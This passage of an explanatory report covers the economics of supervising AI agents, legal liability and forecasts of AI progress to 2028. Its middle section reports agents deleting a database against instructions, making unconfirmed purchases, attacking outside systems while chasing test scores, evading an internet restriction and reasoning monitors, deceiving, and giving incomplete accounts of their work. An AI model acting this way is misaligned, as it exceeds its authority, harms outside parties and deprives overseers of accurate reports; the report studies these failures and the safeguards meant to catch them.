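In practice, $300 of checking should miss fewer errors than $100, which would lower the thresholds in the right-hand column. People also make mistakes, so comparing an agent with a perfect employee makes delegation look worse than it is. If a person doing this task by hand makes an unnoticed $5,000 mistake 2% of the time, the average cost by hand rises from $400 to $500, and the 67% threshold falls to 60%.

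If nobody checks the work and each failure costs $5,000, the agent is cheaper than a person once it succeeds more than 92% of the time. But supervised use is cheaper still until the success rate reaches 97.6%, because below that level $100 of checking prevents more than $100 of expected losses. If each failure costs $20,000, the agent must succeed 99.4% of the time before it makes sense to stop checking. A company can therefore reasonably use an agent every day and still not let it work unsupervised.

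A company also needs evidence that its agent is this dependable. It would need to see about 300 tasks in a row without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 500 to conclude that it is below 0.6%. A new model or a change in the kind of request could make that evidence out of date.

Average losses can hide the worst cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign, but a few are catastrophic. An average loss of $5,000 per failure could mean that 99 failures cost nothing and one costs $500,000. A large bank could absorb that loss, but it might bankrupt a small firm. Restricting what the agent can do, such as which payments it can send, makes more sense in such cases than relying on a low average loss.

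### Actions nobody authorised

The calculation also treats a failed task as merely bad work, but an agent with access to other systems can do damage outside its task. Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases from 2025. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

#### The incidents of 2026

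The most serious known incident occurred in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, when agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This resembles the reward hacking described in the section on training, except that these agents went through another company's systems.

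Later investigations found that OpenAI's agents had also targeted systems of the United Nations and the Australian government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

In response, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

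In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the training run. Monitoring limits damage only if someone acts on the alarm in time. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

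These incidents show that a capable agent can get past a barrier its developer thought was adequate, and an ordinary company is likely to be worse than OpenAI at building such barriers. They don't show how often an office agent will exceed its instructions, because most of the agents involved were in training or security tests, often with fewer restrictions than a commercial product has.

#### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

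OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident. In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

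The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An invoice agent that gets an error message should often try another way, but if the error is that it lacks permission to open the bank records, it should stop and ask. A model trained to overcome obstacles therefore has to learn to distinguish deliberate restrictions from other obstacles.

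OpenAI's earlier models also show that more capable models aren't reliably better at staying within limits. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5. It later reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack in a simulation. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Both findings can be true, because a model may stay within limits in ordinary work and exceed them in an unusual test. A developer's average score for good behaviour therefore isn't enough to justify leaving an agent alone with valuable systems.

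#### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. The clearest changes are in how OpenAI trains and watches its models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes other measures:

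- Before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, it must pass a safety review.
- OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
- It requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.
- It monitors all internal use of its leading models with tools, and most other use.

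The evidence that the model itself behaves better is weaker. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's underlying model and train it further, and GPT-6.2 may be the result. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes comparisons from OpenAI's safety documentation, but they are with GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most tests of whether it follows people's intentions. GPT-6.1 had reportedly done worse than its predecessor, so GPT-6.2 has probably made up much of the difference, but this is an inference.

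GPT-6.2 partly retains a weakness of GPT-6.1. When it reports on its work, it is more likely than GPT-6 to leave out obstacles it knows about. For example, it might fail to open one of five bank accounts, reconcile the other four and report that the reconciliation is complete. An employee would then have to check all five to find the gap. Incomplete reports, like the invented data that researchers have found in agents' work, make checking take more work and increase the share of errors it misses.

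GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both make its good results less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently at work. Mowshowitz therefore thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that. The release shows that OpenAI judged the model acceptable with its new safeguards, but not that the model can work safely without them.

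### Who is responsible

Even a very reliable agent can't take legal responsibility for its work. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing and certify that they made reasonable inquiries. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could use ChatGPT but were responsible for checking what it wrote. Similar rules apply to auditors who sign company accounts and engineers who certify building plans.

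When someone must sign off on an agent's work, the cost of checking it can fall only so far, because the signer is responsible even if the agent is almost always right. Regulators can remove the signature requirement for narrow tasks, as Utah has done for some repeat prescriptions. Without the signature to protect patients, the state has to rely on the list of permitted drugs, early reviews by doctors and the company's insurance.

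#### Decisions about people

California has banned employers from dismissing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. An agent can still gather attendance records or draft a recommendation, but a person has to make the decision. The protection this gives workers depends on how much time and information that person has. A manager who approves 200 recommendations in an hour is unlikely to notice that one is based on another employee's records.

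The European Union's AI Act has broader requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their output, override it and stop them. The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

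Even with the delay, companies aren't free to automate these decisions, because the EU's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The law allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed, but even then people can usually ask for a human to review the outcome.

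#### Courts and insurers

A company that uses an agent can be liable for its errors, as in the Air Canada case described earlier. The supplier may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes software for screening applicants. The court allowed the claim on the theory that Workday had acted on behalf of the employers that used its software. It did not decide whether the software discriminated.

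Governments are also asking courts to act before harm occurs. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for a temporary order barring the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Such an order would affect every company waiting for a new model, including those that supervise their own agents carefully.

Insurance can cover part of the remaining risk, but insurers are wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose policy has such a clause could have to pay for an agent's mistake itself, even if the policy would have covered the same mistake by an employee. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer specialist cover for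 losses from faulty AI tools, through a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. The policy pays out if a tool performs worse than the insurer originally expected, so the insurer has to measure the tool's reliability before setting a price.

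## What do forecasters expect by 2028, and why do they disagree?

The forecasts are decades apart. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, while the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects general AI in 2050. The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions, and partly because forecasters disagree on a few points that evidence from 2027 should help resolve.

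### Where the trends lead

A modest difference in growth rate becomes a very large one within two years. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. The 21 months from then to December 2027 allow 5.8 doublings at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months, but only three at the older rate of one every seven months:

16 × 2^(21 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 900 hours

16 × 2^(21 ÷ 7) ≈ 130 hours

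The table adds a second starting point, the roughly 40 hours that METR's November update implies for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

| Starting point | Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 3.6 months | 900 hours (5 months of work) | 9,200 hours (over 4 years) |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | 130 hours (3 weeks) | 420 hours (10 weeks) |
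| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 720 hours (4 months) | 7,200 hours (over 3 years) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | 180 hours (4 to 5 weeks) | 580 hours (14 weeks) |

An agent with a 900-hour horizon would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five months, provided a program can check the result. If the 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, the agent would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person up to about a month. With a 130-hour horizon, that limit would be three days.

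An agent that reached either figure might still be unable to do a lawyer's job for five months or three weeks. Lawyers rarely get one fully specified assignment that long. They do many shorter tasks, and they also take phone calls, adapt to changed instructions and decide what to do next, which METR's older tasks mostly don't require. Even the lower figure would be a big change for programmers, because many of their separate assignments take less than three weeks.

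Extrapolating OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks also gives conflicting forecasts. The earlier calculation from OpenAI's figures shows that, from March to October 2026, the length of task its agents finish half the time grew 2.6-fold, while the length they finish 80% of the time grew only from 13 minutes to 17. If both keep growing at those rates, the 50% length will reach about 16 hours by December 2027, but the 80% length will reach only 29 minutes. The success rate on tasks of about six hours would be roughly 60% at that date.

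But someone could extend the trend in the odds of success instead of the trend in task lengths. The log-odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by 1.28 in seven months, and two more rises of that size would take the success rate from 35% to 87%. An agent that fails two in five of these tasks needs someone to check all its work, while one that fails one in eight could save far more of that person's time. Both projections use the same four percentages, which are too few to show which projection is better. OpenAI's figures for late 2027 would show this, if the company publishes them.

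### The main forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, dated 10 November. The table also lists other prominent forecasts and one company target.

| Source and date | What would have to exist | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
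| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | As above |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI that can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | The trend in task length continues |
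| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | It arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general AI system" | October 2032 | – |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of its users.

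Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions. Anthropic's expectation is modest, since the time horizon would reach several weeks by the end of 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. Metaculus's "weakly general" system mainly has to pass exam-style tests and play an old video game, while its stronger version must also assemble a model car with a robot. An AI system could take over all of AI research and still be unable to assemble the car. OpenAI's target depends on what the company will accept as an automated researcher, and its "research intern" met a definition that allowed it to ask people for help. OpenAI also says that its reports on research acceleration don't mean it intends to pursue full self-improvement by AI.

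The real conflict is between the AI Futures Project's second forecast and the Institute panel's forecast. Both cover nearly all office work, but the project sets a higher standard, the level of top experts rather than the 90th percentile. Yet the project gives roughly even odds that AI will meet that standard before 2028, more than 20 years before the panel's median date.

The project's forecasts are also conditional on developers not slowing down. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice in 2026, and Lifland and colleagues urge the whole industry to pause. If developers do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that outcome will not show whether the forecast was right.

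#### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up the whole company by less. They then use several methods to project when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

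| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing benefit to software research from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
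| Keep only those runs of the project's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. The first method is a simplified version of the last, two others depend at least partly on people's estimates of their own productivity, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the overall forecast. An error in that report would therefore affect much of the forecast.

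The February date is the weakest. Even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold or greater speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but those runs are a poor guide to what happens next if the model is wrong. The date also moves later if the runs must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well. Lifland and colleagues look for reasons their model failed but reach no firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

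Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts much of the argument but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think the event will probably happen later.

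The scenario greatly overestimated the length of tasks agents could complete. According to Naam, its fast version had agents completing software tasks several months long by late 2026, on a scale like METR's, but the leading models have reached about a week. Naam also calculates that the scenario's figures are more than 100 times too high for real research tasks at 80% success, though part of that gap comes from differences in how people time the tasks.

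Its other predictions have done better. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario earlier in 2026, it found that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue at the leading developers was 80% of the predicted amount, and the speed-up of research by AI was only 17% of the predicted amount. Revenue has since overtaken the prediction. If METR is right about Anthropic, the research speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario.

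Task length has thus been a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. *METR Time Horizons*, the commentary from early 2026, expected agents to double the pace of research once their horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had already doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Perhaps people working closely with agents gain a lot before the agents can do long projects alone, which would fit METR's finding that agents at Anthropic help mostly by assisting people. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

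Other forecasters were too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

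These misses are good evidence against the panel's forecasts for tests but weaker evidence against its date of 2050, because the panel's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation. Scores on mathematics problems have risen much faster than agents' share of ordinary office work.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and the project's model originally relied on METR's time horizons to date it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, improved the model but made the forecasts only slightly earlier. Then, within three months, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved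 from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but this shift was largely due to one report and could reverse just as quickly.

### Will AI keep accelerating its own development?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one faster. If AI doubles the pace of research at first, two years' worth of progress takes 12 months. If each new AI then makes research 1.5 times as fast again, the next step of the same size takes eight months, and the one after that just over five. But if the remaining problems get harder as quickly as the AI improves, the pace will level off and each step will keep taking 12 months.

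METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no significant evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within the next 12 months. But METR said it wasn't confident in the result, and its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. It added that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

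Even the size of the speed-up so far depends on the method. METR's main estimate is 1.9, but its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A figure of 1.1 would mean there has been little acceleration. Extra spending may also account for much of the gain, as Naam points out, and a company can't raise its spending at an increasing rate forever.

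Anthropic has set its own threshold for this, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it now has, judging from the report. The answer may depend on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only AI's part, since the overall pace of progress has roughly doubled but AI's part of the speed-up is only about 1.7 times.

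Anthropic's capability index should make this dispute clearer by the end of 2027. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. A rate well above 29 in 2027 would support the idea that AI's contribution is compounding. If the rate stays near 29, AI has probably given research a large but one-off boost. A fall towards 15 would suggest that much of the gain was temporary. The comparison will need scores for Anthropic's internal models as well as its public ones.

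### Will better coding bring better judgement?

A Superhuman AI Researcher would need research taste, which some OpenAI staff say their agents lack. In the runs of the AI Futures Project's model that match METR's estimate, AI typically already has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

That is hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI's agents still have trouble planning experiments, according to TechRadar. One test and some staff comments can't measure taste precisely, but they suggest the model's assumption is optimistic.

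Agents might get around this weakness in AI research. Good taste saves a researcher from running useless experiments, but a company with thousands of agents can tolerate more of them. Many experiments also produce a measurable result, such as how well the new model predicts text, so developers can train agents on which ideas worked. The cost of large training runs limits this approach, since nobody can try a thousand ideas at full scale. It would also help much less in law or management, where nobody can rerun a case with a different decision.

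METR could repeat its evaluation-design test in 2027. If its researchers began using the agents' designs in their own work, that would be good evidence that the agents' judgement has improved too. If coding horizons reached hundreds of hours and the researchers still rejected every design, the sceptics would have the better case, at least for this kind of work.

### Can reinforcement learning keep scaling?

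*METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace is temporary because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and reinforcement learning takes 1% of it at first, 10% a year later and 50% the year after. The compute for reinforcement learning then grows 35-fold in the first year and 17.5-fold in the second. In the third year it can grow at most sevenfold, and only if the developer stops all other training. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total.

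Before the speed-up, training compute and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year. The commentary therefore predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It adds that progress would also slow if Toby Ord is right that recent gains came mainly from giving models more computing time to answer, because the cost of that time can't keep multiplying either. Even if progress slows, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

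The arithmetic is sound, but outsiders can't use it to predict when developers will reach the limit, because developers don't publish the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. Developers can also get more from the same compute with better tasks, more reliable graders and more efficient methods. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks agents can complete with 50% success doubles every 3.6 months, which shows no slowdown at that success rate.

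Earlier signs may be visible in the 80% horizons. A reader of the commentary pointed out that these barely grew after GPT-4, then jumped, and returned to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's 2025 model o3. Another reader suspected that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons. There is a similar split in OpenAI's data from real research. This evidence doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is the cause.

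Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the shorter doubling time gives about 720 hours by December 2027, and the longer one gives about 180. A METR result near 180 would support the argument that reinforcement learning is nearing its limits, and one near 720 would count strongly against it. The test will work only if METR has enough long tasks by then and reasonably accurate figures for how long they take people.

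### Will chips, power and investors' patience last?

Every forecast of fast progress assumes that developers can keep getting more computing power. *METR Time Horizons* notes that continuing to increase computing power at the current rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Investors could lose patience much sooner, as their unease about debt before Anthropic's flotation showed.

A loss of confidence in 2027 would probably slow progress more in 2028 and later than in 2027 itself, because Anthropic books capacity so far ahead that it has probably arranged most of its 2027 supply already. Late deliveries are a more immediate risk, since Anthropic can't use contracted capacity if the data centre has no electricity or the chips don't arrive. Anthropic's recent shortage of capacity also weakens the case for an imminent collapse in spending.

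Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceX from early 2027, and its decision could help show whether the spending has outrun demand. Cancelling because customers were using less than expected would be a strong sign that it had, but cancelling to move to cheaper chips would be little evidence either way. If Anthropic kept the contract through 2027 and was still paying high prices for extra short-term computing, the limit would be supply, and investors would have less reason to stop funding more capacity.
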